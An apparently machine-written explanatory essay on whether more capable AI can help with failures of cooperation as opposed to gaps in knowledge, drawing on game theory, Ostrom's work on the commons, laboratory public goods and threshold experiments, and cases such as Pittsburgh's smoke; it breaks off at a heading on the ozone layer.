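# Can more capable AI help with failures of cooperation rather than knowledge?

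## How a failure of cooperation differs from a lack of knowledge

A cooperation failure is an outcome that leaves everyone involved worse off than another outcome they could have reached together. Overfishing is the usual example. Each crew does well to catch what it can while the others do the same, but this leaves fewer fish for all of them. Arms races are similar. Economists, political scientists and game theorists have studied such failures for decades, but whether more capable artificial intelligence can help is a newer question. The answer depends on how cooperation failures differ from problems that persist only because nobody has found the solution.

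AI has lately become very good at finding unknown solutions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Nobody had to give anything up for the proof to be accepted. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within about a day dozens of people had compiled it for themselves, and volunteers certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

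Methane is a strong greenhouse gas that escapes from oil wells, gas pipelines and coal mines. These emissions total about 124 million tonnes a year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. Existing technology could prevent about 70% of them. Preventing more than 35 million tonnes would cost nothing on balance, because the captured gas is worth more than the equipment that captures it. Norway banned non-emergency flaring in 1971 and now has the lowest emissions intensity of any country. Engineers know how to prevent most of these emissions and at least one government has shown how to get it done, but the IEA found no sign that emissions fell in 2025.

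People who discuss AI and the climate often disagree about which sort of problem climate change is. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer in September 2026 that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Noah Gordon replied in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) that technical progress may not change political relations quickly enough to avert disaster. The dispute is much older than AI. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) begins by quoting two writers on nuclear war, J.B. Wiesner and H.F. York, who judged that the arms race "has no technical solution" and that great powers would make matters worse if they looked for a way out in science and technology alone.

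### Three kinds of problem

A knowledge problem is one that would go away if the parties learned some fact or method. Suppose a household's radiators are cold because a valve has stuck. Everyone wants heat, but nobody knows about the valve, so a plumber solves the problem by finding it.

In a coordination problem, everyone wants to match what the others do, and the difficulty is settling on the same choice. The LessWrong forum's reference page *Coordination / Cooperation* gives driving on the same side of the road as an easy case and moving everybody to a better social media platform as a hard one. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it, and no driver gains by breaking the rule.

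A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. For example, four flatmates who share a kitchen would all rather take turns washing up than live with the mess, but each would most like the other three to do the work. A clean kitchen is a public good, meaning something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. A flatmate who enjoys it but never washes up is free riding.

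Many writers call all of this "coordination". *Coordination Failures* (Bowles and Chen, 2025) applies the word to overfished waters and tax competition between countries. *A taxonomy of coordination problems*, a LessWrong post, lists the tragedy of the commons alongside friends who cannot find each other at a restaurant because they have no way to communicate. According to the post, though, different obstacles need different remedies, which is a good reason to use the word more narrowly. A phone completely solves the friends' problem, but herders who share a pasture still have the same reason to add another cow even if they can call each other.

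### The public goods game

Economists study social dilemmas with a game simple enough for a classroom. In CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a set of teaching instructions, four students play anonymously, and each receives 20 tokens a round. Each decides how many tokens to put into a common project and keeps the rest. Under the rule in CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A player therefore ends the round with

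20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contributions).

If all four give everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. But a lone free rider, who keeps 20 tokens while the other three put in 60 between them, ends with 20 + 24 = 44, and the three givers get 24 each. A lone giver ends with 8, while the other three have 28 each. The full results for one player, when everybody gives all or nothing, are as follows.

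| How many of the other three give | Result of keeping 20 | Result of giving 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, a player ends up with 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by giving them, because each token given returns only 0.4 to the giver, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gains from giving, since each token given becomes 1.6. Keeping is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a player whatever the others do. All four players keeping is also the only equilibrium of the single round, where an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. It leaves each player with 12 fewer tokens than if all four had given.

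Private and common interests conflict in this dilemma only when each token given returns between 0.25 and 1 to every player. If it returned more than 1, givers would get back more than they gave, so even selfish players would give. If it returned less than 0.25, the four players together would get back less than they put in, so keeping the tokens would be better for the group as well.

The players in this game know all the rules and can do the sums, so a much cleverer player would only arrive at free riding sooner. But a penalty of more than 12 tokens for keeping everything would reverse the choice in every row. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that players sometimes impose penalties themselves, even at their own expense. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fishing and farming communities that do the same.

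### The stag hunt

In another game, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a rabbit, which either can catch alone. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a version in which each hunter gets 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the one hunting the stag gets 0 and the other gets 2. A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best to join in (3 against 2), and a hunter who expects the other to hunt a rabbit does best to hunt one too (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt the stag.

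A hunter does better on average by going for the stag if the other hunter is more likely than not to do the same. If the other goes for the stag with probability *p*, going for the stag is worth 3*p* on average and going for the rabbit is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so the stag is the better bet once *p* passes one half. A shared signal can be enough to raise *p* above that level. A hunter who says "stag, at dawn", and thinks the other believes it, does best by turning up. The same kind of announcement is worth very little in the public goods game, because a player who has persuaded the other three to give gains 12 tokens by breaking the promise.

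Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. *The stag hunt cultivating cooperation to reap rewards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about climate change and other global problems. Suppose catching the stag takes ten hunters and the payoffs stay the same. If each of the other nine independently has a 90% chance of turning up, the chance that all nine do is about 39%, and the sensible choice is to hunt the rabbit. *A taxonomy of coordination problems* mentions one remedy, the assurance contract, which is a pledge that binds its signers only once enough others have signed.

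Clifton has a neat way of measuring the difference between the two games. Greed is what a party gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, and fear is what it saves by refusing to cooperate with a partner who refuses too. In the stag hunt fear is 1 and greed is −1: exploiting a willing partner actually costs the exploiter something. In the public goods game, comparing the top and bottom rows of the table, both are 12. Reassurance can remove fear, but greed goes away only when the payoffs change. (Clifton counts any game with either greed or fear as a social dilemma, which takes in the stag hunt. The stricter sense, in which not cooperating is best whatever the others do, requires both.)

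### A test, and where it gets difficult

These two games suggest a test for real cases, which is to ask what each party would do if they all knew the relevant facts and knew that the others knew them too. If each would do the right thing unprompted, the problem was a lack of knowledge. If each would do it provided the others did, the parties have a coordination problem and need a signal and some trust. If each party's best choice is still not to cooperate, the obstacle is incentives.

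"Facts" has to mean facts about the situation, such as the state of the fish stock or the cost of a repair. It can't include forecasts of what the other parties will choose, because a hunter who knew for certain where the other hunter would be at dawn would have no problem left.

The test gives a split result for methane. Fully informed operators should prevent the 35 million tonnes that would cost nothing to avoid, out of self-interest. Since these emissions continue, either some operators do not know what they are losing, or the estimate leaves out something that matters to them, such as a better use for the same capital. Existing technology could prevent roughly 50 million further tonnes, but the operator would bear the cost while the benefit spreads over the whole world. That part looks like a social dilemma, and telling operators more about their leaks would not by itself give them a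 reason to pay.

Repetition makes the test harder to apply. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, another LessWrong post, argues that many apparent dilemmas (the prisoner's dilemma is the two-person version) change character once one counts future meetings, reputation and contracts. The four-player game is an example. Suppose all four players adopt a rule to give everything as long as everyone has given, and to keep everything in every round after the first lapse. A player who breaks the rule gains 12 tokens now (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in each later round (20 instead of 32). A selfish player therefore has no incentive to break the rule if there will be, on average, at least one more round, as there will be if the chance of another round is always at least one half. Universal free riding is still an equilibrium too, so the players now face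 something like a stag hunt. In theory, cooperation is less promising if the game is fixed at ten rounds. Nobody can punish a lapse in round ten, so selfish players keep their tokens then. Giving in round nine therefore can't secure cooperation in round ten, so they keep their tokens in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

So the test should cover the whole relationship rather than a single round. Information also matters in a social dilemma, because players can hold one another to such a rule only if they can see who gave.

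The other complication is that the test takes the available methods as fixed, but discoveries can change the payoffs. An invention that raised the return on a contributed token from 0.4 to 1.1 would end the dilemma even if nobody became more trusting or honest. A clean source of energy that was cheaper than coal everywhere would do something similar. When incentives are the obstacle, spreading what people already know will not remove it, but new science might.

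Some stubborn problems are neither failures of cooperation nor lacks of knowledge. *A taxonomy of coordination problems* notes that people mistake other things for coordination problems, including cases where the result is not worth the effort. And if a remedy would leave one party worse off, that party's refusal is not a failure of cooperation unless those who gain could compensate it and still be better off. Total conflict is rare, though. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a classification of games with two players and two options each into 144 types, based on how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

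In mixed cases, the facts exist but the people who hold them gain by hiding them. The seller of a used car may get a better price by not mentioning a faulty gearbox. A government that reports an outbreak early may lose trade and tourists. Governments on the brink of war have reason to misstate their strength, which Clifton lists among the standard explanations of why rational states fight. From outside, such cases look like a lack of knowledge, and in a sense they are, but asking for the facts will not produce them because the people who hold them benefit from staying silent. A reader of the post *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* objected in the comments that differences over goals and a lack of trust often cause the information to be missing.

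Most real problems combine these types. Pandemic preparation, a main example in Dafoe and colleagues, involves nearly all of them. Scientists do not yet know how to make some of the vaccines they want. Countries need to coordinate their responses to keep supply chains working. Disease surveillance protects everyone, including those who leave others to pay for it. Admitting an outbreak is embarrassing. A country that has promised to share its supplies will face great pressure to break that promise once its own hospitals fill up.

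### What AI might do

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish AI as a tool that people use, as an agent that acts for someone, and as an aid to a planner who designs rules for a whole population. A finer division is more useful for judging specific proposals. The four-player game shows what each role could change.

- A discoverer finds facts or methods that nobody had. In the game, it might find a way to raise the return of 0.4.
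- A monitor records who contributed what, which any penalty or conditional promise requires.
- An adviser recommends a choice. Honest advice to a selfish player in a single round would be to keep the tokens.
- A mediator, in the everyday sense, helps the players to agree. In game theory the word means a third party that acts for those who delegate to it, under a plan known in advance, for instance "give everything if all four have delegated, and otherwise keep everything".
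- A representative negotiates or decides for one of the players. This is the usual job of an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions such as negotiating or buying on someone's behalf.
- A participant holds tokens and plays, perhaps against other AI systems.

There are five main views about what all this could achieve. The most hopeful is that better knowledge and technology will remove most cooperation failures, because the parties mainly lacked information or because inventions will make cooperation the cheaper choice. Another is that AI agents will make bargaining so easy that people strike the many worthwhile deals that are now too hard to arrange. Researchers in the tradition of Dafoe and colleagues put more weight on AI that mediates between parties and helps them make and enforce commitments. Critics such as Gordon hold that interests and power are the obstacle, and that AI will serve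 whoever controls it unless the public takes control. The bleakest view is that AI makes cooperation harder, since a system that is good at bargaining may be just as good at collusion and threats.

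## What sustains cooperation: evidence from shared resources and laboratory games

Which of these views is right depends partly on how people already manage to cooperate without AI. Many scholars once doubted that people who share a natural resource could look after it. In a 1968 essay, Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the cost of the extra grazing. So each herder keeps adding cows until the grass is gone, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Such a pasture is a common-pool resource, one that many people can use and that each use depletes.

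The villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, have shared a summer pasture for centuries without destroying it. A 1517 rule bars any citizen from sending more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half of any fine. Cheating is difficult because the village already counts the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) collects similar cases from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines.

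Ostrom (2002) agrees with Hardin in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* that valuable resources are ruined when they are open to anyone and nobody makes effective rules. Hardin's mistake was to assume that the herders in his example could do nothing about the rules.

### Eight principles and a water court

Ostrom found eight "design principles" shared by the long-lasting arrangements. She called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary. The farmland around Valencia, Spain, illustrates the principles. Rain is scarce there, the river is unreliable, and a farmer with a drying crop can always gain by opening a gate out of turn. Eighty-four farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 to approve a set of rules, and irrigators in the area have met to run their canals ever since.

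1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In Valencia the right to water belongs to particular plots of land.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more. When water is low, farmers take it in a fixed order, and each may use as much as the crop needs so long as none goes to waste. In a severe drought the neediest crops come first. Farmers who receive the most water pay the highest fees.
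3. The people who live under the rules can help to change them. The farmers on each canal elect its chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal.
4. Monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users. Paid ditch-riders patrol the canals, and each farmer waiting for a turn keeps an eye on the one ahead.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. In nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system, fifteenth-century fines came to a few pennies at most.
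6. Disputes get a quick and cheap hearing. A water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decides each case on the spot.
7. Outside authorities let the users organise themselves. No outside authority has played any part in the day-to-day enforcement of Valencia's rules.
8. Larger systems have several layers. Seven canals run their own affairs, and their syndics meet to decide together when to bring in the low-water procedures.

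The Castellón fine books that survive, for 1443 and 1486, give some idea of how well this worked. Ostrom estimated that the town's farmers had about 25,000 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 thefts, fewer than one for every hundred chances. The guards certainly missed some, but even if they missed three out of four, the farmers followed the rules about 97% of the time.

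Why anyone monitors is a puzzle, because catching a water thief helps every farmer on the canal but takes up only the watcher's time. A selfish farmer would leave the job to somebody else. This is second-order free riding, which means leaving others to do the work of monitoring, punishing or building institutions. Ostrom's answer is that good rules make monitoring easy and worthwhile. The next farmer in line for water is already standing by the canal, so watching takes little extra effort. In Japan, the "detectives" who patrolled village commons on horseback could demand cash and sake from people they caught, and kept it. Monitoring also shows farmers whether their neighbours are obeying the rules, which is useful because most people are willing to comply if they are not the only ones doing it.

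### How the principles have fared

Ostrom drew the principles from a small number of cases, so it was unclear whether they would hold elsewhere. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies. From the more detailed ones, they took 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems. They split three of the principles into two parts each, then recorded which principles each community met and whether it had succeeded over the long term. The totals in the table differ because many case descriptions were incomplete.

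| Condition | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
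| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Each condition was more common among the successes. About a third of the failures had monitors of some kind, but in only one of nine did the monitors answer to the users. Nine cases is a small sample, but two forests in Nepal, both with hired guards, fit the pattern. In one, the users paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over their work, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

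These are correlations, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. One study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and attributed this to villagers hiring guards when a forest is already in trouble. Cox and colleagues worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and thanked her for comments, but they took precautions against bias, such as following each study's own conclusions where their impressions differed. Most of the criticism they found came from theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), compared with 3.73 for all 91 studies.

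Good organisation can matter more than good equipment. Ostrom describes a comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by the national government. The farmers tended to build their dams from mud, trees and stones, while many government systems used modern engineering. The farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food, after allowing for differences such as size and terrain.

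### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Communities that talk, monitor and punish usually differ from other communities in many ways, so field studies can't easily show which of these practices sustains cooperation. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested them separately and together. In every round, eight players received tokens and divided them between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it. Putting a token into the shared investment is like sending a boat to a shared fishing ground.

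Ostrom describes a game in which eight players each have 25 tokens a round. The group earns the most when its members put in 36 tokens in total, but at that point a selfish player gains by adding more, since the others bear part of the loss. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, or 64 in all, and the group earns only 39% of the maximum.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum earned | After subtracting fines and the cost of fining |
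|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking before every round more than tripled the group's earnings, even though nobody enforced the agreements players reached and, in theory, a selfish player should break them. When players could fine one another but not talk, they imposed so many fines, partly in revenge, that they ended up worse off than with no fines at all. Fines worked very well in groups that had talked and then voted to have them, and members of those groups broke only 4% of their agreements. Some of this success may be due to the kind of group that votes for fines, but a single conversation also helped a great deal in groups that had fines imposed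 on them.

Talking did more than help the players work out the best plan. It also let them make promises, build trust and tell off anyone who had let the group down, though they could not tell who it was. In a later study of the same kind of game, published in 1995, Moir announced the best plan to the players. They took more notice of the common interest in the next round and then went back to their old ways. Isaac, McCue and Plott had already found that announcing the best joint plan changed nothing in a public goods game. These results are direct evidence that a social dilemma is not really a knowledge problem.

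The size of the temptation to cheat also mattered. When players had only 10 tokens a round, those who could talk before every round earned 99% of the maximum. A more powerful tool makes cheating more tempting, and Ostrom compares the players with 10 tokens to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and those with 25 tokens to farmers with chainsaws.

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Balliet pooled the results of many other experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, which is a large effect. The increase was much larger for face-to-face conversation than for written messages.

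Without talk or punishment, people usually start out fairly generous and then give less as the rounds go by. Jennifer Zelmer pooled 27 studies of the public goods game in 2003 and found that players gave about 38% of their tokens on average. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to give, but want to give a little less than others do. For example, if everyone gave 90% of the previous round's average, contributions in round ten would be 39% of those in round one, even though nobody was a complete free rider.

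Fehr and Gächter tested whether punishment could stop the decline. They ran the four-player game described earlier for ten rounds. In some sessions, players could see what each of the others had given and then spend tokens to punish them. Spending one token on a player took away 10% of that player's earnings for the round. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens. If each of the others then spends one token to punish the free rider, those earnings fall to 30.8, less than the 32 the free rider would have had by giving everything.

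Players paid to punish one another, although a selfish player never would, least of all in the last round or in a group that is about to split up. The further someone's contributions fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players gave nothing in the final round, whereas with it, 82.5% of players whose groups had stayed together gave all 20 tokens. Punishment also raised contributions when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. Fehr and Gächter think anger explains why players punished. People who had cooperated were furious with those who had not, and this made the threat of punishment believable.

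Those players were students in Switzerland. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world, and in some places people punished the most generous players as heavily as the free riders. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the cities where students soon learned to profit from cooperating. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial number paid to punish people who had been more generous than themselves. In some groups this cancelled out the benefit of having punishment at all, which suggests that the usefulness of punishment depends on who people think deserves it. Herrmann and colleagues found that punishing generous players was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and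 weak norms of civic cooperation. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit the link some commentators have drawn to a lack of democracy.

### When knowledge does change the game

In the experiments so far, better information about the best joint plan helped little. The results can be very different when a group faces a danger point, such as a level of warming beyond which an ice sheet collapses.

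In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing everything. The risk, which they knew from the start, was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest. With a 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target and the others only just missed it. One group in ten reached it with a 50% risk, and none did with a 10% risk.

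Those results make more sense given what the players stood to gain. A player in a group that shares the cost equally ends with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player ends on average with €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The groups with a 10% risk did better by keeping their money, so they were not failing to cooperate. If they had learned that the true risk was 90%, they would have had a good reason to contribute.

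The players in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to raise. In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what would happen if players did not know the exact amount. Groups of ten contributed poker chips to avert a catastrophe that would cost each player €15. Each player could give up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed also paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge a number of chips, but neither was binding.

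Some groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips. If one more chip would reach it, giving that chip costs a player at most €1 and saves that player €15, so even a selfish player gives it. If all ten players expect one another to give 15 chips, none of them gains by giving fewer. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, but it leaves everyone much worse off. The threat has turned a social dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which the main difficulty is trusting the others to cooperate.

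Other groups knew only that the danger point lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 (1% of €15) to the player who gives it, and the chip also returns its usual €0.05. The player gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, so a selfish player keeps it, even though the ten players together would gain €2 from it. This is the public goods game again, with a return of 0.2 to each of ten players.

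Real players behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Most groups that knew the danger point avoided the catastrophe. Groups that did not know it gave far less, and catastrophe was almost certain for them. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. This makes sense because a player whose chip would prevent the catastrophe has good reason to give it whether it saves €10 or €20.

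The same sums show how precisely scientists would need to locate the danger point. If it lies in a range *w* chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/*w* plus €0.05 to the player who gives it. This covers the €1 cost only when *w* is less than about 16. Even cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would leave selfish players with the same reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg found a sharp divide of this kind in a further experiment, published in 2014, that varied the width of the range. Groups often stayed clear of the danger point when the uncertainty was small, but almost always crossed it when the uncertainty was large.

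So research can sometimes turn a social dilemma into a much easier problem, without anyone becoming less selfish. But this works only if there is a danger point, the damage beyond it is bad enough, and scientists locate it quite precisely in time to avoid it. Many shared resources just get steadily worse with use, so they have no such point to find.

### From villages to states

About 600 people live in Törbel, and the laboratory groups had between four and ten members. It is much less clear whether the same methods would work for countries. Ostrom compared the players who did badly when they could not talk to large unorganised groups exploiting an international commons. Countries can talk, but they face other difficulties.

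States are less bound to one another than neighbours are. Singleton and Taylor, two of the critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss, argue that Ostrom's successes all depended on a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". A farmer in Valencia can't easily move the farm to another river, and needs the goodwill of the next farmer along the canal. Even in villages, these ties weaken when people have other options. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation in those with closer connections to towns and markets.

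Cooperation can also be hard to start. In Ostrom's account, each user weighs the gain from new rules against the effort of agreeing on them, the short-term losses from changing habits, and the long-term burden of monitoring and upkeep. If these outweigh the gain for every user, the rules stay as they are. Even if some users would benefit, new rules need the support of a large enough coalition, all of whose members expect to gain. Where one leader decides, that coalition may be a single person. Where the rules need unanimous consent, as they do among states that can refuse to sign a treaty, one government that expects to lose can block a plan that would benefit all the others. A coalition that can impose its rules on everyone else avoids this problem, but it may also shift the burden onto those who opposed them.

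Cox and colleagues could not test whether the principles apply to large-scale systems, because their sample included none. They thought it plausible that several would, including fair shares of costs and benefits and ways to resolve conflicts. They also agreed with the critics that the list is incomplete, because it omits outside forces such as markets.

### Six things that cooperation needs

The cases and experiments suggest that somebody has to perform six functions for cooperation to last. Some mainly require information and labour, which more capable AI might make easier to supply, while others require authority or consent, which people have to grant.

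- **Knowing the resource** takes information and labour. Of four American oyster fisheries that one study compared, the two that assessed their stocks seemed to be the more sustainable. Users still have to trust the figures.
- **Talking** takes time and some skill, and anyone can help with that. But an agreement needs the consent of the people who will have to keep it.
- **Monitoring** is mostly information and labour, and satellites now do some of it. The users need some authority over the monitors, though, as the two Nepali forests suggest.
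- **Graduated sanctions** need information about who did what and why, and then the authority to make the penalty stick. The Japanese villages could go as far as banishing someone.
- **Settling disputes** takes labour to establish the facts and authority to end the argument. At Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishing communities and newcomers had no workable way to settle who could fish there. In 1999 the conflict led to the shooting of four people.
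- **Making the rules** depends almost entirely on authority and consent. When the Nepali municipality of Dhulikhel banned villagers from taking anything from a forest, even fallen twigs and leaves for animal bedding, few people obeyed and the forest came under heavy pressure.

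## The view that better knowledge and technology remove most cooperation failures

According to the most hopeful view, selfishness explains fewer cooperation failures than people assume. Some happen because the right people never find one another, and others because existing technology makes the harmful choice cheaper. More capable AI might help with both, since it is good at searching and getting better at inventing.

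### People who never find one another

When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, the marines occupied one side of the island and the army the other, and their radios were incompatible. An army officer who needed to reach the marines had to walk to a pay phone and go through Fort Bragg, a base in North Carolina. The researcher John Wentworth tells this story in *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* and argues that in most real coordination problems, as in this one, the people involved would happily help one another if they could communicate.

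Cooperation can also fail because people lack a common language, rather than a channel of communication as the soldiers did. Wentworth suspects that econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have already solved problems that hold up biologists with large data sets, but the two groups use different terms and rarely talk. A small firm that makes doilies has a matching problem, because it has no easy way to identify its potential customers, though there are probably plenty among 300 million Americans.

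Wentworth uses "coordination problem" broadly, for almost any case in which people miss a chance to help one another. A dictator can decide which side of the road everyone drives on, but can't help a doily maker find people who want doilies just by issuing a decree. Missed opportunities also differ from one another, and the people who would benefit may not know about them, so Wentworth thinks a third party has to search for these opportunities. AI seems well suited to this because one system can read research in both biology and econometrics and compare it without waiting for anyone to ask.

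The reader who objected that goals and trust matter too also saw little justification for the word "usually". Wentworth replied that problems of trust and of understanding have the same cause, because people in a large society deal with more strangers and meet each one less often, so they have less reason to trust each other and less time to understand each other. He still thought that most of these problems would go away if the right two or three people spent a day in a room talking, and that most of those people would like to do so.

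Ostrom's experiments give Wentworth some support, since talking helped the players a great deal, though not just by spreading information. But his examples leave out the hard cases. Nobody in Grenada gained from the bad radios, whereas each of Hardin's herders gains by adding a cow. Wentworth defends "usually" by arguing that information problems should become more common as societies grow. That may well be right, but it does not show what share of today's problems they make up.

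### When cooperation becomes the cheaper choice

Technology might help even where people's interests conflict. An externality is a cost or benefit that an action imposes on people who had no say in it, such as smoke from a neighbour's chimney. Economists usually recommend taxes, subsidies or bargaining for externalities. *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the harm usually subsides only after somebody invents a technology that makes what is best for society cheap or profitable for individuals.

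Suppose ten countries emit the same pollutant. Cutting emissions costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. Each cut is worth 20 in total, but the country that makes it loses 3, whatever the others do. So no country cuts, and none gains anything. If all ten cut, each would gain 20 − 5 = 15.

If a discovery lowers the cost to 1.5, each country gains 0.5 by cutting, even if no other country does. All ten then cut because it is in their own interest, and each ends up with 18.5 without a treaty or an inspector.

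A smaller improvement might achieve nothing by itself, even if it brings the cost of a cut below the 20 that the cut is worth to everyone. The cost has to fall below 2, which is what a country gets from its own cut.

| Cost of a cut | Gain from cutting alone | Gain to each if all cut | Penalty that would make each country cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 15 | more than 3 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 17.5 | more than 0.5 |
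| 1.5 | 0.5 | 18.5 | none |

If better technology halved the cost of cutting from 5 to 2.5, every country would still refuse to cut. But a treaty would be much easier, because a small penalty would now be enough to get countries to cut.

Somebody also has to pay for the discovery. Suppose the research costs 30 and would bring each country 18.5, or 185 in total. No country would pay for it alone, so the research itself becomes a public good that nobody provides. The essay similarly calls technology "a big externality problem", since inventors collect only a small part of the value they create. More capable AI could help considerably by making the research cheaper. If it cut the cost from 30 to 10, a single country would gain by paying for all of it, though it would still prefer that another country paid.

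### Pittsburgh's smoke

In the 1940s the smoke in Pittsburgh was sometimes so thick that the authorities turned on the streetlights at midday, according to PBS's *For low-income Pittsburgh, clean air remains an elusive goal*. People burned coal in steel mills, trains and homes. Decades of campaigning led to a 1941 law that required households to use cleaner fuel or special burners. But the city delayed enforcing it until 1947 because of the war, and industry won concessions.

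A pipeline brought natural gas to the Pittsburgh area. Utilities' revenue from gas rose from $67 million in 1938 to $140 million ten years later, and diesel engines replaced coal-burning ones on the railways. *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination* quotes Joel Tarr and Karen Clay of Carnegie Mellon University, who credit gas rather than public policy with the city's first period of clean air. The essay adds that even a perfect agreement in 1905 would have left Pittsburgh to choose between dirty air and too little energy. Gas gave the city both cleaner air and more energy.

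A writer for The Society Pages, a sociology website, credits the law for the cleaner air. Much of the smoke came from household furnaces, and the law forced people to buy clean fuel or smokeless equipment. The air cleared after the war, just as gas was spreading and the city was starting to enforce its rules, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible. Heavy smoke had been declining since long before 1941, which counts against giving the law all the credit. Still, the law may have led households to replace coal furnaces they would otherwise have kept for years, and cheap gas must have made it easier to obey.

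The essay lists many other successes, from vaccines to fire-resistant buildings, but it also gives leaded petrol as an exception. Cleaner cars needed new technology, and governments still had to require it. A reader asked what justified the word "most" and was told that no systematic analysis had been found. A list of successes can't show how often technology fails to solve such problems.

### The ozone layer

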